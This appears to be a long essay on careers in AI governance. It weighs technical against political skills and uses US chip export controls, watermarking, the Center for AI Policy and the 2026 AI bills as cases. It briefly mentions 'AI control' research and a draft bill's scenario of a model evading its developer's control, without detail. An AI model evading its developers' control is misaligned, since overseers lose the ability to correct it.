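In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office in the US Department of Commerce, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to limit China's use of AI for weapons, military planning and surveillance. To write the rule, officials had to define an advanced chip in numbers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two tests, and the new control covered only chips that met both.

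The processing test multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The communication test measures how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Its threshold is 600 gigabytes per second.

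Nvidia's A100 met both tests. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its link speed is 600 gigabytes per second. It exceeded the score threshold by 4% and matched the link-speed threshold exactly, which suggests that officials set them with this chip in mind.

A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that its link speed was 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had known since late August that the government was restricting the A100, and said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. The company also said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to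 reach that limit.

| | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 threshold | 4,800 | 600 | – | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |

The A800's score in the table assumes that Nvidia changed only the link speed, as 80,000 Hours describes. The chip was still over the processing threshold, but the rule covered only chips that also reached the link-speed threshold, so Nvidia could sell it legally.

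An industry analyst told Lee that the slower link was a clear downgrade for a data centre using thousands of chips. But a year later the government concluded that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped link speed as a criterion. CSET noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter.

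Under the new version, the strictest controls covered data-centre chips with either a processing score of at least 4,800, or both a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (roughly the score divided by the chip's area) of at least 5.92. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips, which companies could sell to China only after notifying the government.

The density test addresses a workaround that nobody had needed yet, buying more, smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a score of 4,992 and a density of 6. If a designer cuts it in half, each half scores 2,496, well under 4,800, but the rule still covers it because its density is still 6. If the designer cuts it into quarters, each scores 1,248, which is below the 1,600 floor, so the rule no longer applies. This gap is less useful than the old one because the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, but it shows that designers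 can still avoid a better threshold by making chips that fall below it.

The 2022 rule also counted "operations" without defining the word, a less famous flaw that mattered because the industry has no single definition. The A100 scores 4,992 if a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but only 2,496 if it counts as one, which would leave the chip outside the rule. Companies pointed out the ambiguity in their comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and wrote a new definition with its technical advisory committee on information systems. Thea Kendler, a Commerce Department official, credited the committee's "tremendous help" in remarks published by the trade newsletter WTTL.

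This is good evidence that technical details decide whether a policy works, but weaker evidence that a shortage of specialists caused the failure. The bureau had consulted its technical committees before the 2022 rule too. It said national security required it to act quickly, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. More experts might not have helped much without time to look for loopholes. The bureau also uses the committees to consult industry, and a chip company's engineers may have little reason to point out a gap their employer could use. The case is therefore strongest for specialists who work for the government or independent groups and can study a rule before officials are in a hurry to issue it.

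Finding the gap afterwards took little expertise, because Lee's report listed the A800's specifications beside the A100's and the relevant number was easy to see. The hard part was predicting which of the two thresholds a manufacturer could most cheaply get under.

Knowing about a gap doesn't close it, either. In October 2023 the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China (the cloud loophole mentioned earlier), and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a new rule on sales to third-party data centres in November 2026, three years after the bureau described the problem. Specialists had done their part long before, so the delay must have come from elsewhere in government.

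### Watermarks

Policymakers sometimes commit to a technical solution before anyone knows whether it works. One example is watermarking AI-generated content, which means adding a signal that people can't perceive but a detection program can. By 2024 the idea had become popular with policymakers in the EU, US, UK and G7. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) pointed out that it was unclear whether current methods could achieve what those policymakers wanted, or would keep working as AI improved. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) still gave watermarking as an example of policymakers promoting an uncertain solution.

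Suppose a law requires AI companies to watermark text so that schools can identify essays written by AI. A student could ask a second model to reword the essay, which might remove the watermark, and someone who runs a downloaded model could turn watermarking off. And if a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written by humans, a school district that collects 10,000 such essays will accuse 100 innocent students.

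A watermark might still work for other purposes, such as letting a company recognise its own model's output when nobody has tried to hide it. A specialist can tell legislators which purposes are realistic and help write a testable requirement that specifies, for example, how much editing the signal must survive and how many false alarms are acceptable.

### The work for technical people

In 2022, one expert estimated that the equivalent of only about 8 to 15 full-time people were doing technical governance work focused on large-scale AI risks. Those calling for more people in the field had already identified many jobs for them to do.

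Much of the case for specialist technical knowledge concerns enforcement. Hardware engineers could build devices that count the computations a chip performs, so that a regulator could tell how much computing power a developer has used. Software engineers could write tools that audit models or search satellite images for secret data centres. Specialists in heat and electromagnetism could look for the traces that hidden chips give off.

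Information security was another large category. Someone who steals a model could run it without safeguards, and a developer that fears theft might rush to release a model before testing it properly. Regulators need good security too, because companies won't share sensitive data with an agency that can't protect it.

The list also included forecasting AI progress, which helps officials decide where to set a threshold, and developing technical standards, which turn a safety method into precise requirements that a regulation can cite. Some technical people could direct grants or advise policymakers and do little engineering. Later versions added testing models for dangerous abilities and "AI control", or ways to supervise and constrain systems that may not be trustworthy.

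*Techies Wanted* adds that technical work can reduce the downsides of good policies, which is easy to overlook. For example, restricting access to a model's weights would make it harder for researchers to study how the model works. Software that lets them run experiments on the model without taking a copy would ease that problem and remove a reason to oppose the policy. In the simple model, this raises reach.

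### Targets, capacities and one unsolved problem

Reuel and colleagues organised the field more systematically. They say technical AI governance can identify where a policy is needed, inform the choice between policies, and provide the means to enforce or comply with one.

They then sort the open problems by target and capacity. A target is the part of AI development or use that people want to govern: data, computing power, models and algorithms, or deployment. A capacity is something people must be able to do to govern a target. Four capacities apply to every target: assessment, access, verification (checking whether a claim is true) and security. The other two apply across the whole field. Operationalisation turns principles and laws into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring tracks how AI development and its effects are changing.

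A good example is the problem of how an outsider can verify what a developer has used its computing power for. Suppose a rule applies only to training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 A100s would take about 93 days to reach that number. A regulator can count the chips and read the electricity meter, but can't tell from either whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The developer could also split the run between two data centres, so that each appears to be under the threshold.

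The regulator could demand the code and data, but these include trade secrets and possibly customers' private information. One proposal is to fit the network switches that connect the chips with devices that recognise the pattern of a large training run. The devices would have to be cheap, resistant to tampering and unable to reveal anything else about the work. Designing them requires knowledge of networks, cryptography and hardware security, and a sense of how much certainty a regulator needs and how much inspection a company will accept.

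The framework identifies problems, and Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all of them have solutions. They call many of the tools hypothetical and speculative, and say that solving every problem they identify would still not solve AI governance.

### What people have built since

Progress has been most visible in measurement. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, judged by how long those tasks take people, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, developers would within about a year and a half exceed a legal threshold set at ten times today's largest training run.

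Testing still takes a lot of work. METR often spends several person-months on one set of tests, because people have to do the tasks for comparison and then work out why the agents succeeded or failed. Transluce, another research organisation, has built Docent, a tool to speed up the analysis of agents' behaviour. If tools like this make good testing easy enough, developers may test more even when no law requires it.

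Legislators have increased the demand for such tools. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and a California law, SB 53, creates similar expectations. But, as with watermarking, the law relies on technology that is only partly developed. There are few tests that outsiders can repeat, so developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems.

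There has also been some progress on checking where chips are, which was one of the open problems in 2024. In late November 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia was expanding its tracking of its products. A seller's tracking is useful, but a government that doubts the seller will still want an independent check.

Some technologists argue, using examples from other fields, that technology can create the political will for a policy as well as enforce it. They conclude that technical people should build tools instead of moving into politics, where they would give up their main advantage. For example, oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane for years before infrared imaging from space revealed the leaks and which operators were responsible. The EU then set satellite-verified standards for fuel imports.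 Similarly, machines that test cars on rollers made fuel-efficiency standards possible, and genetic sequencing of bacteria lets food regulators trace an outbreak to its source.

These examples show that measurement can make a policy possible, but they were chosen because they succeeded. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, yet global emissions rose for decades afterwards. Measurement seems to help most when it identifies someone who can fix the problem fairly cheaply, as with a leaking gas well. When a test finds a dangerous ability in a company's most profitable model, the company can't fix the problem so cheaply.

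### How much technical depth is enough

The word "technical" covers very different amounts of knowledge. Designing a tamper-proof chip or a cryptographic audit takes a researcher or an experienced engineer. 80,000 Hours says this work requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. Reuel and colleagues sort their problems by the background each suits, and a cryptographer will find suitable ones in four of the six capacities.

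Advising takes much less technical knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours, a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often enough for someone's knowledge to be highly valued in Washington. *Techies Wanted* suggests that a think tank would probably be satisfied with a computer science degree that included a couple of AI courses, or a couple of years at a machine learning start-up. The experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours stressed the ability to act as a bridge between technical and policy people. A senator's aide needs to know what a computing threshold means in practice, so an adviser who can explain it clearly may be more useful than a better engineer who can't.

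The chip rule required both deep and basic technical knowledge. Its drafters needed to know chip architecture very well to define processing performance in a way that works for every type of chip. A basic understanding of chips and a habit of looking for loopholes were enough to notice that a manufacturer could lower the link speed and leave everything else unchanged.

The low bar for advisers is encouraging for applicants, but it weakens the argument from scarcity. If a couple of AI courses are enough, a political aide could take them, and many thousands of computer science graduates already qualify. The shortage would then exist more because qualified people don't want the jobs than because too few people could do them. 80,000 Hours says that AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, that the gap widens with seniority, and that policy jobs are often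 less secure. Courses alone won't end a shortage with these causes, so it may last for years, but it could shrink quickly if policy jobs paid more or technology companies hired fewer graduates.

A short course can teach someone what fine-tuning is, but it's less likely to teach them to recognize when a company engineer's confident claim is wrong. How much technical knowledge an adviser needs probably depends on whether someone more expert can check their work.

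### When good tools serve bad policies

A specialist can make a policy more workable without making it more likely to be right. In the simple model, raising workability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the value of a policy with a 40% chance of being right from −1 to −1.2. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Hardware that lets a government monitor the largest AI projects, for example, could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

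The chip controls offer a milder example. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The bureau said that allowing the sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The change applies to chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the old threshold, and memory below a set speed. Officials therefore decided which chips could be sold by using the measure that engineers had refined to restrict them. A precise definition of processing performance is equally useful for either policy.

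Defenders of technical work can reply that advisers don't have to accept every aim. A software engineer who had moved into AI policy urged others to ask who would use a tool and how before building it, and to tell powerful clients frankly where their plans would probably lead. The fine-tuning story suggests that such advice can change minds. But asking good questions about aims is a strategic skill that a computer science degree doesn't teach.

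### Missing the governance question

Engineers can also solve the wrong problem. By one account, engineers who designed the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, pursued more certainty than the governments needed. This delayed the negotiations and let opponents argue that the treaty's guarantees weren't good enough. A good engineer naturally wants to reduce the error rate, but a negotiator may only need it low enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

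*Techies Wanted* makes a related point about tools for reducing a policy's costs. A researcher who doesn't understand how the work is supposed to help the policy could drift into one of the many similar topics that don't help it. They might, for example, spend two years improving a privacy technique that no auditor needs.

Bucknall's answer is communication in both directions, with policymakers setting the goals and technical experts working out which ways of reaching them are feasible. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall said the team saw technical work "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". This division of labour is sensible when the goal is clear, but technical experts have no definite goal to work towards when policymakers don't yet know what they want, which Muehlhauser found to be common even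 among veterans of the field.

### Jobs that are mostly writing

80,000 Hours warns that some of these roles are less technical than they sound, and that people in them may spend more time talking and writing about technology than building it. It considers political and bureaucratic skills just as important as technical ones for policy work in government. *Techies Wanted* adds that most executive branch jobs would involve a lot of work unrelated to AI risk.

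Some people prefer writing to engineering, but the choice between them also depends on whether technical knowledge is the scarce skill. If an adviser spends most of the week on memos and meetings, a clear writer with modest technical knowledge may do better than a brilliant engineer. Still, one technical fact can matter more than many memos. An adviser who points out that a chip maker can get under a threshold by changing one number has justified several months of meetings. But the adviser has to be included in the discussions before officials publish the rule, which depends on trust and timing as much as on knowledge.

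### Knowledge that goes out of date

Someone who mastered the 2022 chip rule had to relearn it a year later, and the important numbers changed again in 2026. Knowledge of particular models or tests may become outdated even sooner. This makes it risky to spend several years becoming an expert on one narrow topic.

The underlying ideas last longer. Companies will keep designing products around thresholds, and chips that work together will still have to exchange data. Someone who understands why link speed affects training can learn a new formula in a day. 80,000 Hours also thinks that a single widely read analysis of one technical issue can establish a newcomer as a credible voice, so a person may benefit from specialist knowledge before it becomes outdated. A later section discusses how much AI progress itself will change this.

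### Hiring engineers when they're needed

If policymakers need technical answers only occasionally, they could buy them. An agency could pay a contractor to build a monitoring device or offer a prize for the best design, and keep its permanent jobs for people who know the institution. This would work well for some problems. Once the government had a formula for processing performance, for example, any competent engineer could calculate a chip's score. The January 2026 rule also uses outsiders, since it requires independent testing of a chip in the US before a company can sell it to China.

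Contracting is much harder when nobody has defined the problem. Before an agency can put out a tender for restricting the chips that are useful for training advanced AI, someone has to decide what makes a chip useful, which features a manufacturer could change, and how many harmless products the rule may catch by mistake. An agency without technical staff would also struggle to judge the bids or notice that a finished product doesn't solve the problem. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty with strategy research.

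Contractors have other clients. An agency that relies on the industry it regulates for technical advice can't easily tell when that advice is self-serving, so it needs at least a few staff who can.

An office may need only a few technical specialists, however. If their main task is to turn vague aims into well-defined questions and check the answers, a small team could provide work for many outside engineers. The first specialist in an office would be far more valuable than the tenth, so a newcomer's value would depend heavily on whether the office already had one.

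## The case for political experience and relationships

Even a good policy without loopholes has no effect until someone with authority adopts it, so some people in AI governance think strategists and technical specialists both overrate research. They argue that the field already has enough good proposals, that the hard part is getting them adopted and carried out, and that officials listen mainly to people they trust. In the simple model above, they want to increase reach.

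80,000 Hours similarly argues in its 2026 review of US government work that an idea matters only if a legislator puts it into a bill or a regulator turns it into an enforceable rule. Somebody then has to get the details right, handle the politics between agencies and draft language that holds up. The review doesn't measure how often problems at this stage hold a policy back. But the cloud loophole in the chip controls fits this account, since officials described the problem in 2023 and were still working on rules for foreign data centres in late 2026.

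Implementation is partly technical, as the chip rule showed, so a bottleneck there creates jobs for specialists as well as for people with political skill.

A more distinctive argument is that legislators who can't judge a claim about AI have to decide whether to trust the person making it. 80,000 Hours warns that success in Washington depends on more than having the right ideas.

### Three researchers for every advocate

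Jason Green-Lowe made the fullest version of the case in his 2025 seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Green-Lowe, a lawyer, ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for laws to prevent AI catastrophes and was then about to run out of money. He values the field's work at roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so better ideas add almost nothing if advocacy is close to zero. This resembles the simple model, in which powerful advocacy for a harmful idea also makes things worse.

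Green-Lowe counted the researchers and advocates at organisations working on US AI governance, using the organisations' websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. People with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as researchers, and those with titles such as "government relations associate" counted as advocates. Managers and support staff counted according to what their teams did. The total was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

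These numbers are rough. Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, so most readers can't check the classifications. The list omitted CAIP's own ten employees, who expected to lose their jobs, and counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. It also omitted government staff, who do much of the implementation. Job titles are also a poor guide to how think tank researchers spend their time. Green-Lowe tried to account for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which still left almost three researchers per advocate.

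Flynn had compared AI governance to a building site where the framers are waiting for the foundation. Green-Lowe used the same comparison to argue the opposite. A crew of 1,000 can keep a full-time surveyor busy, but in a crew of two, both people should be building. Similarly, a theoretical paper may help other researchers, who help drafters, who help advocates, but it achieves little if there are fewer than 60 advocates. Green-Lowe wanted perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to draft concrete policies and most of the rest to do advocacy.

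This comparison is weak in one way, because AI policies go out of date, while a survey stays accurate as the crew builds. Officials had to rewrite the chip thresholds within a year. The supply of research may also be smaller than a headcount suggests. Brundage (2024), then a manager at OpenAI, had the impression that AI policy was short of senior researchers who could work independently, even though junior jobs attracted too many applicants.

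*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by former CAIP research fellow Tristan Williams (2025), estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct lobbying. The share appeared to be less than 2% based on publicly listed grants, but funders don't report every grant, so Williams gave a range of 1% to 15% with 90% confidence. Someone familiar with the funding offered 2.5% as a best guess. These figures don't measure the same thing as the staff ratio, because they leave out other kinds of advocacy and the funding total includes technical safety research.

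### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. It held 406 meetings with congressional staff, endorsed about a dozen bills, and in three cases persuaded an office to change a draft bill. None of those three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. Williams wrote that CAIP didn't really know how much difference its work had made.

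In 2025, Open Philanthropy and several other funders declined to fund CAIP. According to Green-Lowe, none offered specific criticisms; they said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that third parties had advised against a grant. Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts among the staff of five funders, and suspected that funders favoured people like themselves. One grant manager replied that public complaints like this could make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

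Commenters on CAIP's appeal for donations disagreed too. One gave $10,000, while another warned that when every major funder has declined to fund an organisation, they may have a good reason they don't want to make public.

CAIP, which was built on the idea that advocacy was what the field lacked, closed when it ran out of money. After talking to people who knew the funders, Williams came to blame CAIP itself more. It had hired too quickly, which left gaps in technical expertise, and it lacked a clear, agreed direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. Other advocacy groups have started up without any public sign of money trouble, so CAIP's closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general.

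Coefficient Giving has given another reason why a policy group shouldn't depend on one big funder, which is that the source of a group's money affects its standing. For example, a right-of-centre group benefits from donors who are recognisably right of centre, and a large grant from a funder with ties to effective altruism might reduce its influence.

Advocacy has had at least one clear success. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* counts the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among the field's most influential work, and notes that the campaign relied on philanthropy. This is better evidence for advocacy than CAIP's meetings are, although blocking a proposal in Congress is usually easier than passing one.

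### Knowing whom to ask, and answering in time

Political skill starts with knowing who does what. In Congress, a member's personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff tend to be more involved in writing bills. The appropriations committees control agency budgets, and 80,000 Hours says this makes them more important for AI policy than people often realise.

Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) describes how advocates prepare for a meeting. They find out what an influential senator's chief of staff has said about AI, look for someone who could introduce them, and connect the bill to something the senator already cares about. Senator Grassley is a good person to approach about protecting whistleblowers, while Senator Hawley, who distrusts big technology companies, is a good person to approach about compulsory audits. One of the most common questions in CAIP's meetings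 was what another group thought of its proposal, because most offices want to support bills that can pass. Advocates can answer that question only if they have already talked to the other groups.

Green-Lowe estimated that a typical staffer who covers several subjects can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Much of what staffers need to know isn't new. In December 2024, at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and one conversation helped them more than another year of research would have.

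Speed also matters. Suppose a committee is about to vote on an amendment, and a staffer asks whether it would exempt a particular company. A good answer that afternoon could change the text, but even a better one would be useless after the vote. Brundage makes a similar point about research papers, which can be too abstract for any current decision or arrive after the decision has been made. He adds that insiders can more easily anticipate opportunities.

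*The US AI policy landscape*, a careers guide, gives a larger example. When COVID-19 struck, long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight. They had built their expertise and connections before the crisis, when few people were paying attention. Because they had both, the example supports combining connections with subject knowledge rather than choosing connections instead.

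People learn political skills mostly by practising them. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but also learns how policymakers talk and meets people who may matter later. Green-Lowe thought writing papers was a very inefficient way to build these relationships. He suggested that nervous beginners start with less controversial policies or in state and local politics.

It's less clear how long the learning takes. Green-Lowe expected new advocates to be useful after a few months, and thought an average of four hours' training would stop well-intentioned people from sounding partisan. But according to Williams, most AI safety advocates have more than ten years' experience, and beginners have few ways to enter the field. Funders could end the shortage quickly if a few months are enough, but if it takes ten years, someone who starts now may be ready too late.

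Each may be right about a different task. Another campaign group, with about one employee, briefed 18 members of Congress in five months and said it hadn't relied on existing political contacts. Getting a meeting may therefore be fairly easy to learn, while negotiating the text of a bill may take a longer apprenticeship. Research on lobbyists in other fields, covered in a later section, gives a better idea of what contacts are worth.

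### Knowing what to ask for

Strategists such as Flynn would object that advocates first need to know which policies are good. Green-Lowe answers that research has already settled enough, and that a developer should have to check with someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. In 2023, Muehlhauser called his support for his own list of policies tentative, but Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 this was too cautious.

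Green-Lowe supported this argument with a calculation. CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million and the industry about $1 billion a year. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, over 900 times the annual cost.

However, this assumes that the law would reduce the danger. If it were equally likely to increase the danger by the same amount, for example by giving the public false confidence, the expected benefit would be zero. The stakes are so high that the compliance cost hardly matters, so the case for the law depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely to help than to harm. Green-Lowe's argument requires odds only slightly better than even, but an advocate still has to show that a particular bill meets that standard.

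### The bills of 2026

The bills that reached Congress in 2026 are a good test of whether enough proposals already exist. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, negotiators in the Senate's bipartisan talks disagreed over how far a bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

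In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main test, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

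Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and didn't include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a bill a company circulates needn't be its ideal, but thought this one was a very bad sign even as a starting point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then agreed to revise it.

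CAIP's model law and Anthropic's draft both relied on independent evaluators. But CAIP would have let a government office block a release whenever it wasn't satisfied with an audit, while Anthropic's draft required evidence of imminent disaster to do so. So people who agree on independent evaluation can still disagree about who may block a release and on what grounds. The field seems to have enough ideas, as Green-Lowe claimed, but it has too little agreement on the wording of bills. This makes people who can draft and compare bills more valuable, and they need legal and technical knowledge as well as contacts.

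Strategic judgement is also necessary. Hashim feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one later, but others might see it as a first step. An advocate has to decide which is more likely before telling a staffer whether to support the bill. But more research won't settle every such dispute. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and a company can have those interests however much it knows about the risks.

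### When power changes hands

A political career can tie a person to one party. 80,000 Hours says jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and that even a past donation can effectively lock someone into a party for many roles. Political appointees usually leave when the other party wins the White House. Some then wait at a think tank or a government contractor until their party returns to power. Civil servants stay, but 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior position.

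High turnover also makes contacts less durable. Officials retire, departments restructure, and staff often have to rebuild relationships with new colleagues and bosses. 80,000 Hours lists this, along with long hours and low job security, among the reasons government work can lead to burnout.

Advice about helping the cause can conflict with advice about protecting a career. One reviewer told Williams that a shortage of donations to political committees linked to advocacy groups was perhaps those groups' biggest bottleneck. Williams was undecided about such donations because they might increase partisanship. Someone who hopes to work for either party has a further reason to be careful about donating.

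The cause itself can become tied to a party, and a commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already happened. The commenter said advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and when it adopted some, Republicans turned against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another commenter thought Republican opposition was real but weak, citing Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers.

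Green-Lowe agreed with the second commenter, having found that Republican staffers weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe blamed the advocates for backing an executive order, which can be identified with only one party, instead of insisting on bills with sponsors from both parties. The first commenter replied that few people expected Congress to act soon, so an order appealed to anyone who thought time was short. The order also drew attention to safety testing, but President Trump later revoked it.

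Obernolte and Trahan's partnership suggests that the damage wasn't permanent, at least in the House. But two members can work together while most of their colleagues stay divided, and the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism show that suspicion remains.

### Mistakes that stay in the law

A think tank can correct a bad report much more easily than Congress can correct a bad law. Williams noted that Congress has historically passed less than one full repeal per two-year term on average. Green-Lowe saw this durability as a reason to focus on Congress, because a victory there would probably still matter when AI became most dangerous. But a mistake would last just as long. In the simple model, durability increases both G and L, which makes getting the direction right more important.

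A failed bill can also do lasting damage. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that if even California couldn't enact a fairly modest AI safety bill, SB 1047, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety laws was weak. Green-Lowe replied that waiting wouldn't have avoided the fight. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so opponents would notice a serious bill whenever it appeared. That is a good argument against hoping to pass a law quietly, but advocates can still wait until they have more allies.

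Williams suggested writing an expiry date into a law, or requiring Congress to renew it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft similarly limits its override of state laws to three years, after which states would regain their powers unless Congress acted. But good laws would also expire unless their supporters won another vote, perhaps with a different party in power.

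## The case that the answer depends on the job and the person

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, hopes to fill about 40 posts in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The lawyers need at least two years' experience in a relevant area of law and must know the legal problems that AI raises. Knowledge of EU policy is only a bonus for the technology specialists, and knowledge of AI is only a bonus for the paralegals. But an investigation could fail if the office lacked any one of these groups. For example, a fine may not survive an appeal if the engineers ran a test badly or if somebody missed a deadline.

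People who think the right skill depends on the job generalise from teams like this. In the simple model, a field that is very weak on one factor gets little from the other two. They also argue that people differ in what they could become good at. *The US AI policy landscape* claims that someone who suits a role can often achieve vastly more in it, and that poor fit often leads to burnout. It gives no figures for either claim, though the second is plausible for someone who hates networking and takes a job in Congress.

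### Five paths compared

The table draws on guides from 80,000 Hours and on job advertisements. Which skills are essential and which are useful is a matter of judgement, and individual jobs will differ.

| Path | A normal week | Essential | Useful | Usual ways in | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance research | Reading papers, building or assessing tools, writing up what a rule could achieve | Quantitative skill, knowing how AI systems work, clear explanation | Policy experience, an advanced degree | A computing or engineering background, then a fellowship or a published analysis | Usually less pay than industry, some short contracts |
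| Policy research at a think tank | Reading, drafting, revising, briefing officials | Choosing good questions, clear writing, judgement | Time in government, data skills | Earlier research, fellowships | Distance from decisions, work that may go unused |
| Legislature or agency | Memos, meetings, hearings, drafting or enforcing rules | Earning trust, knowing the institution | Technical knowledge (essential in some agency posts), a policy or law degree | Internships, campaigns, fellowships | Long hours and low starting pay in Congress, party ties |
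| Governance inside an AI company | Assessing product launches, writing safety policies, working with engineers | Understanding models and their risks, working across teams | Government contacts | Several years in policy or safety research | Less freedom to publish, conflicts of interest |
| Outside auditing | Designing and running tests, checking results, writing reports | Research or engineering skill | Policy knowledge | Machine learning or software work | Dependence on what companies agree to |

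Someone hired for a particular skill can spend much of the week on work that has little to do with it. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Burke describes working in the House and the Senate after a job at an AI start-up. That experience helped Burke advise a senator's office on AI legislation and draft amendments to the annual defence bill, some of which became law. But Burke also met constituents and lobbyists and did whatever else the member needed, and most of this work takes more tact than knowledge of AI. Burke guessed that hundreds of hours went on meetings that emails could have replaced.

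The work also changes with seniority. In April 2024, Brundage was managing a policy team at OpenAI and spent a disproportionate amount of time in meetings, with some time for reading, writing internal memos and commenting on other people's drafts. Before becoming a manager, Brundage spent more time leading single research projects, which typically took months. Someone who chooses a path because they love research may be promoted into a job with less of it.

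Companies and outside auditors may examine the same model for different reasons. Anthropic's listing for a *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk* describes a job assessing the company's launches for safety risks and getting other teams to reduce them. An auditor needs tests that outsiders will believe, but doesn't have to persuade product teams. According to METR's listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the best models are nearing the limit of what METR's best-known test can measure. Its staff therefore have to develop a replacement while they keep testing new models.

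Some jobs don't fit any of the usual labels. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* describes a post in the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The adviser helps decide which risks the team should research, but also arranges ethical approval, recruits engineers and briefs officials. They need to understand studies but don't need to be able to conduct them. The advertisement discourages anyone who only wants to work on strategy. A small team may need one person to be both its strategic generalist and its all-round organiser.

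### Pay, security and freedom

The adviser earns £44,620 to £52,090. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff. The lowest technical grade has a base salary of £39,850, less than the adviser's, but the British government adds a "technical allowance" of at least £25,150 for the skill, which brings the total to at least £65,000.

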